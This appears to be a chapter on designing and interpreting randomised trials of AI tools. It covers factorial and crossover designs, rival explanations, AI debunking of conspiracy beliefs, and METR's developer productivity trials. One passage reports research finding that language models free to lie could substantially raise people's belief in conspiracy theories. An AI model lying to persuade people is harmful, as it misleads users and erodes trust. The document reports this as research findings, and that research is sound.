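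Removing a part shows how much it adds when the others are present, not its share of the total effect, so the losses from removing each part need not add up to the effect of the whole. For example, the assistant and the training might together raise the score by 12 points. If they catch many of the same mistakes, removing the assistant might lower the score by only 2 points and removing the training by only 3, which would make both seem unimportant. If neither works without the other, removing either one loses all 12 points, which would make each seem responsible for the whole effect.

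### The clinic trial as a factorial

In a *full factorial*, the authority would randomly assign clinics to all four combinations. Every clinic then helps to estimate both the effect of the assistant and the effect of the training:

average effect of assistant = ½[(0.64 − 0.60) + (0.72 − 0.67)] = 0.045

interaction = (0.72 − 0.67) − (0.64 − 0.60) = 0.01

To find the sample size, treat each case as independently right or wrong. A proportion p estimated from n cases has variance p(1 − p)/n. Adding p(1 − p) over the four cells gives

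V = 0.2400 + 0.2304 + 0.2211 + 0.2016 = 0.8931

The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting the four proportions, so its variance is V/n. The average effect is half of a similar sum, and halving an estimate divides its variance by four, so its variance is V/(4n).

At the 5% level, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. To get such a result 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.842 standard errors further out, or 2.802 in all. Squaring 2.802 gives 7.85, and therefore

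average effect: n = 7.85 × 0.8931 / (4 × 0.045²) ≈ 865 cases per cell

interaction: n = 7.85 × 0.8931 / 0.01² ≈ 70,000 cases per cell

Detecting the interaction takes 81 times as many cases, because the larger variance multiplies the number by 4 and the effect, which is 4.5 times smaller, multiplies it by about 20. For novel causal claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which would raise the 865 to about 1,470.

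A trial with 865 cases per cell estimates the interaction to within about plus or minus 6 points, and could reliably detect only interactions of about 9 points or more. A non-significant interaction in such a trial is therefore poor evidence that the two parts work independently. As with models and harnesses, an average can hide a large interaction. If the assistant lowered accuracy by 4 points without training and raised it by 5 points with training, its average effect would be only half a point. The authority should therefore publish all four accuracy rates.

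The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but the lottery assigns whole clinics. Cases from one clinic share doctors, habits and kinds of patients, so they tend to turn out alike, and the fiftieth case from a clinic adds less information than the first case from a new one. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between clinics. With 50 cases per clinic and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The average effect then needs about 3,000 cases per cell, from 60 clinics, and the interaction about 242,000. Collecting more cases from the same clinics soon stops helping. However many cases a clinic supplies, they are worth no more than 1/ρ, or 20, independent ones, so the trial needs at least 44 clinics per cell. The authority could reduce the penalty by randomising clinicians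 within each clinic, at the risk that colleagues share the assistant's advice.

### Using the same people or clinics over time

In a *crossover*, each clinician works for one period with the assistant and one without it, in random order. Differences in skill between people then don't affect the comparison, so the study needs far fewer participants. In the simplest case, it needs (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups, where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. If r is 0.6, it needs one fifth as many.

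A crossover separates the assistant from the training only if everyone had the training beforehand. Its estimate is biased when the effect of one period carries over into the next. Suppose the assistant adds 5 points, and clinicians who use it first keep 2 after they stop using it because they have learned something. Their scores differ by only 3 points between periods, while the scores of clinicians who use it second differ by 5, so the trial's average estimate is 4. A break between the periods lets novelty fade but doesn't make people forget what they learned. The authority can't use a crossover to test the training itself, because people would keep what they learned from that too.

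A *staged rollout* introduces the parts at different dates. Phased rollouts are among the solutions Paskov and colleagues collected from their interviewees. The authority could train the clinics in January and introduce the assistant in April. But if every clinic follows the same calendar, the assistant's effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that happens in April. Training may also take time to have its full effect. If it has added 5 points by April and 7 by June, a simple comparison of the two dates would wrongly attribute 2 points of the training's effect to the assistant.

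Choosing at random when each clinic gets the assistant solves most of this. Some of the clinics trained in January would get the assistant in April and others in July, and the authority would compare the two groups in May and June. The comparison ends once the last clinic has the assistant, so the trial cannot measure effects that appear later. If the provider updates the model during the rollout, the early clinics start with a different system from the late ones. Every clinic is trained before it gets the assistant, so the trial cannot measure the assistant's effect in a hospital that skips the training.

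### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Researchers have used several of these designs to separate the components of one AI treatment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with the model. It argued against the theory and answered the person's evidence in a randomly chosen group, and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest.

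Afterwards everyone rated the same sentence again. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In the first experiment, belief had not significantly recovered two months later.

Those figures predate a correction. *Science* issued an expression of concern, and Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results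 in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The control condition was a good choice. Both groups talked to the same AI for the same number of rounds and rated their belief twice, so neither contact with an AI nor the second rating can explain the difference. But the debunking conversation combined several things that could have changed people's minds: facts, a source that people may consider impartial, a patient and friendly tone, and a fairly long exchange. According to the abstract, many believers can change their views if they see "sufficiently compelling evidence". This attributes the effect to the evidence, but the experiment tested the conversation as a whole.

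*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and its second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

| Version | People | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from full version (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version, first experiment | 333 | | 10.9 | |
| No facts | 129 | AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
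| Just the facts | 127 | AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | 137 | Replies are about half as long | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Overt | 132 | People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Adversarial | 131 | Instructions call the exchange a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Abstracted summary | 164 | Rated sentence leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
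| Belief first | 137 | People rate their belief before going into their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Full version, second experiment | 336 | | 14.6 | |
| Single message | 364 | One tailored message replaces the conversation | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Unrelated topic | 203 | For example, cats versus dogs | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

(The differences take people's initial belief into account, so they don't exactly match the falls.)

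Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. Even its 3.8-point reduction may overstate the effect of persuasion without evidence, since scores also fell by 1.4 points among people who only chatted about cats and dogs or another unrelated topic. The 2025 preprint, *Just the facts*, had called this version's result a null effect.

The other results are less conclusive than they look, because each comparison in the first experiment had 80% power only for a difference of 6 to 7 points, more than half of the full effect. A feature responsible for a quarter of the effect would usually have gone undetected. For each of these versions, however, the researchers put the probability that it kept at least half of the effect at 97% or more. That is enough to rule out the idea that the effect mostly depends on a hidden aim, a friendly framing, long replies or the way people rated their beliefs.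 Conversation itself may contribute something, since the single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

The active part may also be broader than "facts". The version without facts removed both evidence and reasoning, so it can't show which mattered more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a theory that participants were unsure about, in four experiments with 3,996 people. When the models were free to lie, they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People may therefore be persuaded by anything that looks like evidence. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

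Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether telling people they are wrong is enough to lower their belief in a false claim, using 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. AI conversations tailored to information and those tailored to values both lowered belief more than a bare statement that the claim was incorrect, and the two did not differ significantly. The AI checked facts in both kinds of conversation, so the result does not show that an appeal to values works without fact-checking.

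### An AI or a person

People might also change their minds because they defer to a machine, or because they find it less embarrassing to back down in front of one. To test this, a researcher can keep the AI and change only what participants believe about it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) did this in a two-by-two factorial experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They presented GPT-4o as either an AI or an "expert", and had it write in either a neutral or a more human tone. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

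The label changed two things, however, because an "expert" is both human and knowledgeable. If people trust experts more and humans less, the two effects could cancel. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by presenting Claude Sonnet 4 as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and rose by 0.8 in a control conversation about the fire service. With a human label, belief fell by 5.9 points more than with the AI label (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

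The studies differ on whether the label matters, perhaps because they covered different topics or because opinions of AI worsened between them. But they all show that people do not need to think they are talking to a machine for the effect to occur, which rules out deference to AI as the main cause. The source can still matter in other ways. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, models persuade people less when they seem politically biased.

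### Checking that only one thing changed

A *manipulation check* measures whether a treatment changed what researchers meant it to change. In a design that isolates one part, it should also confirm that the other parts stayed the same. The authority would check that staff in the assistant clinics opened the software and that the other clinics did not use chatbots. It would also compare the length and content of the case reviews.

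Checks on the conspiracy experiments showed that the instructions given to the AI had side effects. Costello and colleagues had a language model rate the AI's first message in each conversation. When the AI was told not to use facts, its messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence, as intended, but also 1.8 higher on stories and metaphors and 0.6 higher on harms and empathy. The instruction had therefore replaced evidence with stories instead of simply removing it. If stories put people off, they account for some of the lost 7 points. The concise version cut the number of words per conversation from 1,226 to 588, but the number of factual claims only from 26 to 18. Its replies were denser as well as shorter, so its success doesn't show that the amount of evidence is unimportant.

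Changing one thing at a time is especially hard in conversations, because participants respond to the treatment and the AI then responds to them. Boissin and colleagues found that participants who thought they were writing to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary. Participants who are told different things about who they are writing to may therefore receive different arguments, even if the model's instructions are identical.

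Researchers also need to check whether participants believed the label. In the same study, 45% of those with the "expert" clearly described a human in their final comments, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers kept the sceptics in the main analysis, which preserves the randomised groups but makes any effect of the label look smaller. Ballot and colleagues instead removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but did not apply the same test to the AI group. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade in general, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

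About 182 people remained in the human-label group. By a rough calculation, if the 87 excluded people had stayed and changed their beliefs as much as the AI-label group did, the advantage of the human label would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4. It would disappear only if those 87 had become about 5 points more confident in their theories. The exclusion probably inflated the difference but is unlikely to have created all of it.

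### Why mediation analysis is weaker

*Mediation analysis* tries to find the active part without a separate group for it. Researchers measure something that may lie between treatment and outcome, called a mediator, and fit two equations:

M = a₀ + aZ + e₁

Y = b₀ + c′Z + bM + e₂

The treatment Z changes the mediator M by a, and a one-point change in M is associated with a change of b in the outcome Y. The product ab is the *indirect effect*, the part of the treatment's effect that supposedly runs through the mediator.

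Ballot and colleagues used this method to ask why the human label worked better. People with that label rated their partner 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale, and each additional point of neutrality was associated with a belief 5.65 points lower after the conversation. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 points, nearly two thirds of the difference in belief between the labels.

The study randomised the labels but not how neutral participants found their partners, so *a* is a causal effect and *b* is only a correlation. Open-minded people may both see others as neutral and change their minds readily. Participants also rated neutrality after the conversation, and those the AI had persuaded may have rated it as neutral for that reason. In either case, *b* would be large even if making a partner seem more neutral changed nobody's beliefs. Adjusting for time per case has the same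 problem, and a larger sample does not fix it.

Researchers would have to vary neutrality to test it directly, for example by telling some participants who had funded their partner and what the funder wanted. The version without facts tested the role of evidence in this way, and it supports that role much more strongly than the preprint's finding that reasoning was the only significant mediator. Participants' explanations, which mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, are weaker support still, because people often do not know what changed their minds. Mediation analysis is most useful for deciding which part to remove next.

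### When to test only the bundle

Separating the effects of the parts requires many more cases. If cases were independent, the authority could detect the 12-point effect of its whole programme with about 480 cases, 240 per group. The additive trial would need about 2,650 and the factorial about 3,460. When money is short and nobody knows whether the programme works at all, it makes sense to test the whole programme first and test its parts separately only if it succeeds. However, a harmful part could cancel out a useful one, leading the authority to abandon both. Testing only the whole programme is also enough for a pragmatic trial whose users will adopt all of it or none.

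The authority must then attribute the result to the whole programme, in the title and press release as well as in the methods. "The assistant, supported by training, raised accuracy by 12 points" would be inaccurate, because it still presents the assistant as the cause. The authority should add that its trial did not estimate the assistant's separate effect.

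## Testing a confound as a rival explanation

The trial may be over and the money spent before anyone questions the health authority's 12-point gain. The authority can still ask whether something other than the assistant produced the gain, and what evidence would show that. A *rival explanation* is a specific cause, other than the claimed one, that would produce the same result. It has to be specific because "something else might have done it" applies to every study and can't be tested.

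The approach comes from Donald Campbell, who argued that researchers need to exclude only "plausible rival hypotheses", not every conceivable one. In his foreword to Robert Yin's *Case Study Research* (1984), he described this strategy, rather than experimentation, as the core of the scientific method.

### When a confound becomes a serious rival

A confound is a serious rival if it differed between the groups, can affect the outcome, works in the right direction and is large enough. Here are five candidates for the authority's gain:

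| Candidate | Differed between groups? | Can affect diagnosis? | Would raise accuracy? | Could add 12 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and case review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| A bad winter for flu | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| A new logo on the login screen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time lost installing the software | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Staff expecting the assistant to help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

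Only the training and case review meet all four conditions. The last condition needs some care, because three rival explanations that each account for 4 points could together explain the whole gain, even though none could alone.

Null and negative results also have rival explanations, but these must lower the measured effect rather than raise it. If the trial had found no gain, serious rivals to the conclusion that the assistant is useless would include the time lost installing the software, chatbot use in the comparison clinics, and treated staff hardly opening the assistant. Evaluators tend to look for rivals when a result surprises them, so a disappointing result may be examined much harder than a welcome one.

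### Rivals in a case study

Yin applied Campbell's idea to case studies, which often have no comparison group. He advised researchers to look for evidence for each rival as hard as they look for evidence for their own explanation. The rivals he listed include another intervention that produced the whole effect, another that produced part of it, and the way people carried out the intervention. For the clinics, these could be the case review alone, the case review together with the assistant, and a manager who pressed staff to take accuracy seriously.

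METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. No otherwise identical company without AI exists for comparison. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. An obvious rival explanation was that Anthropic was using more computing power to train them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited about 80% of it to AI assistance.

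The evidence against computing as a rival explanation doesn't establish the 80%, since other causes could explain what computing doesn't. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, and Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the remaining explanations fit it. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

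### Running the assistant silently

The best way to test a rival explanation is to find a prediction on which it differs from the main explanation. Both explanations of the clinic result predict a 12-point gain overall, but they differ on where the gain should appear. The assistant can directly help only with cases on which it gives advice, whereas training and case review can help with any case.

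To use this difference, the authority needs to know which cases in the comparison clinics the assistant would have advised on. It can find out by running the software on each case there and storing its advice without showing it to staff. Penda Health did this in Nairobi to count the alerts that its comparison clinicians would have received.

Suppose the assistant advises on two thirds of cases. To contribute an average of 5 points across all cases, it must contribute an average of 7.5 points on the advised ones, because 7.5 × 2/3 = 5.

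| Explanation | Gain on advised cases | Gain on other cases | Gain on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and review add 7 points everywhere, and the assistant adds 7.5 where it advises | 14.5 | 7 | 12 |
| Training and review do everything | 12 | 12 | 12 |

More generally, if the assistant advises on a share q of cases,

assistant's contribution = q × (gain on advised cases − gain on other cases)

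This gives 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 points in the first row and zero in the second.

The calculation assumes that training and review help equally with both kinds of case, which may be false. The assistant may give advice mostly on difficult cases, where clinicians make more mistakes and training has more to correct. If training and review added 14.5 points on those cases and 7 on the rest, they would produce the first row exactly, even if the assistant had no effect. The authority could check this by training the treated clinics a few weeks before it switches the assistant on. If the gain is already larger on the cases where the silent assistant would have advised, the assumption is false.

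The test also assumes that the assistant has no effect on cases where it says nothing. Staff may apply what they learn from its advice to those cases, or take its silence as a sign that their diagnosis is right. If learning added 3 points on those cases, the gain there would be 10 points, and the formula would give 3 points when the assistant's real contribution was 6.

Finally, the software has to sort cases the same way in both groups. Its advice depends on what staff type, and trained staff may describe a patient more fully. In Nairobi, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell among clinicians who had the tool, so having the tool changed which visits counted as "advised". The authority can avoid this by running the same version of the software on the text of each test case before any clinician adds to it.

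With silent running, the authority doesn't have to recruit more groups of clinics, but it needs many cases. If comparison clinics diagnose 60% of both kinds of case correctly and cases are independent, detecting the 7.5-point difference takes about 2,800 cases per group, compared with only 240 for the 12-point gain. A new trial that gave everyone the training would need fewer cases in total, so silent running makes most sense as an addition to a trial that is going ahead anyway.

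### Dose, unaffected outcomes and bounds

If the assistant causes the gain, there should also be a *dose response*, with clinics that use it more gaining more. But keen clinics may both use the assistant more and take the case review more seriously, so a correlation between use and accuracy fits either explanation. The authority could solve this by setting each clinic's dose by lottery, so that the software shows its advice on a random quarter, half or all of the cases where it has any. If the assistant adds 5 of the 12 points at full dose, and its effect is proportional to the advice shown, the total gain would be 8.25, 9.5 and 12 points at the three doses. If training and review cause the whole gain, it would be 12 points at every dose.

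Some outcomes can respond to only one of the causes. Suppose the assistant cannot interpret X-rays, but the case review covers them. An improvement in reading X-rays would be evidence that the review works. But the review may not work equally well for other diagnoses, so this result can make the rival explanation more credible without measuring how many of the 12 points came from the review.

When the trial's own data can't separate the explanations, other studies may show how large an effect a rival explanation could have. In the sham experiments described earlier, expectation changed performance by at most about 1%, far too little to explain a 12-point difference. Paper forms accompanied an 11-point rise in accuracy in the 1986 study of abdominal pain, so if the authority's assistant came with a new form, the form would be a serious rival explanation until somebody tested it. These comparisons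 are weaker when the studies differ from the trial, and the sham experiments differ a lot because participants clicked on targets for half an hour rather than working in a clinic for a year.

### METR's trial with software developers

The most thorough public search for rival explanations in an AI trial followed a negative result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on mature open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had contributed to those projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

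Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

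Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between people could not produce the result. Because they defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. The researchers estimated the effect with the equation

log Tᵢ = α + βAIᵢ + δ log Fᵢ + εᵢ

where Tᵢ is the time task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast stands for the task's difficulty. The change in time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of 0.174 means 19% more time.

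Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Comparing the average times directly gave a 34% increase, but the AI condition had, by chance, received slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the tasks they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

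The developers' forecasts make it unlikely that their expectations explain the result. Nobody was blinded, but the developers expected AI to help, which would normally make AI look better. Afterwards they mistakenly believed that it had saved them time, so studies that ask programmers how much time AI saves them may be unreliable.

### Twenty-one candidate explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, comparisons between subsets of tasks and 143 hours of labelled screen recordings. Ten are possible artefacts of the experiment. Most of these ten are rival explanations in Campbell's sense, because they could make tasks take longer even if AI did not make the developers less productive.

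| Possible artefact | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because of the study | Several said they sometimes did | No clear difference between those who reported normal use and the rest | Unclear |
| Tasks were unrepresentative | They were shorter than usual and left out code review and design | Developers called them standard work | Unclear |
| Developers did more on each task with AI | 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16) | Those who reported doing more were slowed less | Unclear |
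| Developers chose the order of tasks | They could have done the tasks without AI when they were fresher | Nobody reported doing so | Unclear |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | One developer later said he would be unlikely to take part again | Nobody raised it during recruitment | Unclear |
| The AI editor was unfamiliar | Some used a different editor without AI | 24% slowdown among those with comparable editors | Unlikely |
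| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | AI used in 3 of 54 recordings where it was banned, and unused in 16.4% where it was allowed | Both were uncommon | Unlikely |
| Developers left tasks unfinished | 7 without AI and 6 with it | 21% slowdown among developers who finished everything | Unlikely |
| The measure of time was unreliable | Developers reported their own times | Recordings gave 25%, and self-reports on the same tasks 24% | Unlikely |
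| The statistical method was fragile | | Other methods also showed a slowdown | Unlikely |

The slowdown is also in the wrong direction to be explained by participants using AI when it was forbidden or not using it when it was allowed. Both make the two conditions more alike, so they would normally shrink a real time saving towards zero, not turn it into a slowdown.

Most of the remaining 11 factors are reasons why AI might really have slowed these developers. They affect where else to expect a slowdown, but they are not rival explanations for the finding.

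| Possible reason | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much faith in AI | Developers believed it saved time even afterwards | They were not slowed on tasks where they forecast the largest savings | Likely |
| Developers knew the projects well | Larger slowdown on familiar kinds of task | Small subsets | Likely |
| Projects were large and complex | Developers said AI did worse in such code | No small projects for comparison | Likely |
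| AI output was unreliable | Developers accepted under 44% of it and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning it | | Likely |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge | Developers said it missed important context | Mostly interviews | Likely |
| Developers traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Some noticed no difference in effort | Unclear |
| First drafts were worse | 15 minutes of work after review with AI, 9 without | Not significant, and quality looked similar | Unclear |
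| Developers lacked skill with the tools | Only 44% had used Cursor before | Similar slowdown with and without that experience | Unclear |
| Developers waited for the AI | 4% of their time | Some hardly waited | Unclear |
| The tools used too little computing | More might have made the AI more reliable | Earlier studies that found time savings also used little | Unclear |
| Models were out of date | | Most were leading models at the time | Unlikely |

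The 4% spent waiting shows how to put a bound on a factor. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 4% of 119 is just under 5 minutes, about a quarter of the slowdown. Waiting can have cost more than that only if it also led to distraction. (One developer said he spent such time on Twitter.)

The results on experience show that a dose response can be fragile. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use seemed to save about 25% of his time, which suggested that the others needed more practice. A second developer then told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and in fact had over 100 hours. Including his tasks reduced the estimated saving for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

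Becker and colleagues conclude that artefacts are unlikely to be the main cause, and the evidence mostly supports this conclusion, but two artefacts remain serious rival explanations. Developers may have done more work on each task when AI was available, and their self-reports are weak evidence that they did not. Developers may also have saved the AI tasks for when they were tired. Putting the tasks in random order would have ruled out the second explanation with little extra effort.

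### The follow-up, and developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The design was much the same, but it paid $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the experiment to measure the effect of AI. Many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

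The returning developers took 18% less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the real savings.

Developers held tasks back before the coin toss, so the comparison among the submitted tasks remained fair, but it no longer covered the work for which they valued AI most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the four fifths of tasks that developers submit and 60% on the fifth that they withhold. If all tasks are equally long, the average saving is about 15%, but the trial measures 4%. Abandoning tasks after the toss makes the comparison itself unfair. If developers give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI are the quick ones, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

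The returning developers' change from 19% more time to 18% less is larger than chance would easily produce. A direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.02 if the two estimates are independent.

Selection is a poor rival explanation for this change because it would hide time savings. Timekeeping errors are a better one. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If they left out the agent's running time, the recorded times for tasks with AI would be too short. Better tools are still the most likely explanation, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

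METR has since tried a different comparison condition in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had AI, and they were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, so refusal should be less of a problem. But it estimates what a newer model adds to an older one, and doesn't measure how people would do with neither.

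### Where the programming evidence stands

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, including METR's 2025 trial. The average standardised effect was 0.33 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero.

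The researchers suggest that simplified laboratory tasks may amplify the benefit. That is plausible, but research quality and the choice of measure are rival explanations. All seven laboratory studies had a high risk of bias, compared with a minority of the other estimates. All seven also measured time, while most of the others counted code or commits (saved sets of changes). Across all settings, the average effect was 0.50 in studies with a higher risk of bias and 0.08 in the rest, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.089). With so few studies, nobody can separate the effect of the setting from the effects of research quality or the choice of measure.

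Some studies are also hard to assign to a setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. They call it a lab study, but Maier and colleagues count it among the company studies. Counts of output can also mislead. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

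As in the studies of AI tutors, Maier and colleagues found that the effect on exam results for students learning to program was 0.76 where the exam allowed AI and −0.06 where it did not.

The productivity studies date from 2022 to 2025, and many tested early versions of GitHub Copilot, so they are weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026.

### Wording the claim

A claim should name the whole bundle, the comparison condition and any serious rival explanation that the study did not exclude. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that *uplift* implies improvement, which makes it a poor word for a result that nobody knows yet. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for the same reason. Even "speedup" can be confusing, as when METR's follow-up reports "a speedup of -18%". This means that tasks took 18% less time, and putting it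 that way would be clearer, because a reader could easily take a negative speedup for a slowdown.

| Too broad | Better |
|---|---|
| AI slows programmers down | In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks in projects they knew well when they could use AI tools than when they could not use generative AI. They may have done more work on each task with AI. |
| AI coding tools now save 18% of developers' time | Ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, on tasks they were willing to risk doing without it. The interval includes no effect, and some times were hard to measure. |
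| AI helps programmers more in the laboratory | Laboratory studies report larger effects than field studies, but they also have a higher risk of bias and use different measures. |

The list of rival explanations should include only those that meet the four conditions. If a paragraph mentions every conceivable limitation, readers can't tell serious rivals, such as the case review, from trivial ones, such as the logo on the login screen.

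For the clinics, the claim could read: "Over one year, clinics that received a diagnostic assistant, two hours of training and a weekly case review diagnosed 72% of test cases correctly, compared with 60% for clinics that received nothing new. The training and case review may have produced the whole gain." If silent running then showed gains of 14.5 points on advised cases and 7 on the rest, the authority could replace the last sentence with: "The gain was larger where the assistant gave advice, which suggests that it contributed, unless the training helped more with those cases."
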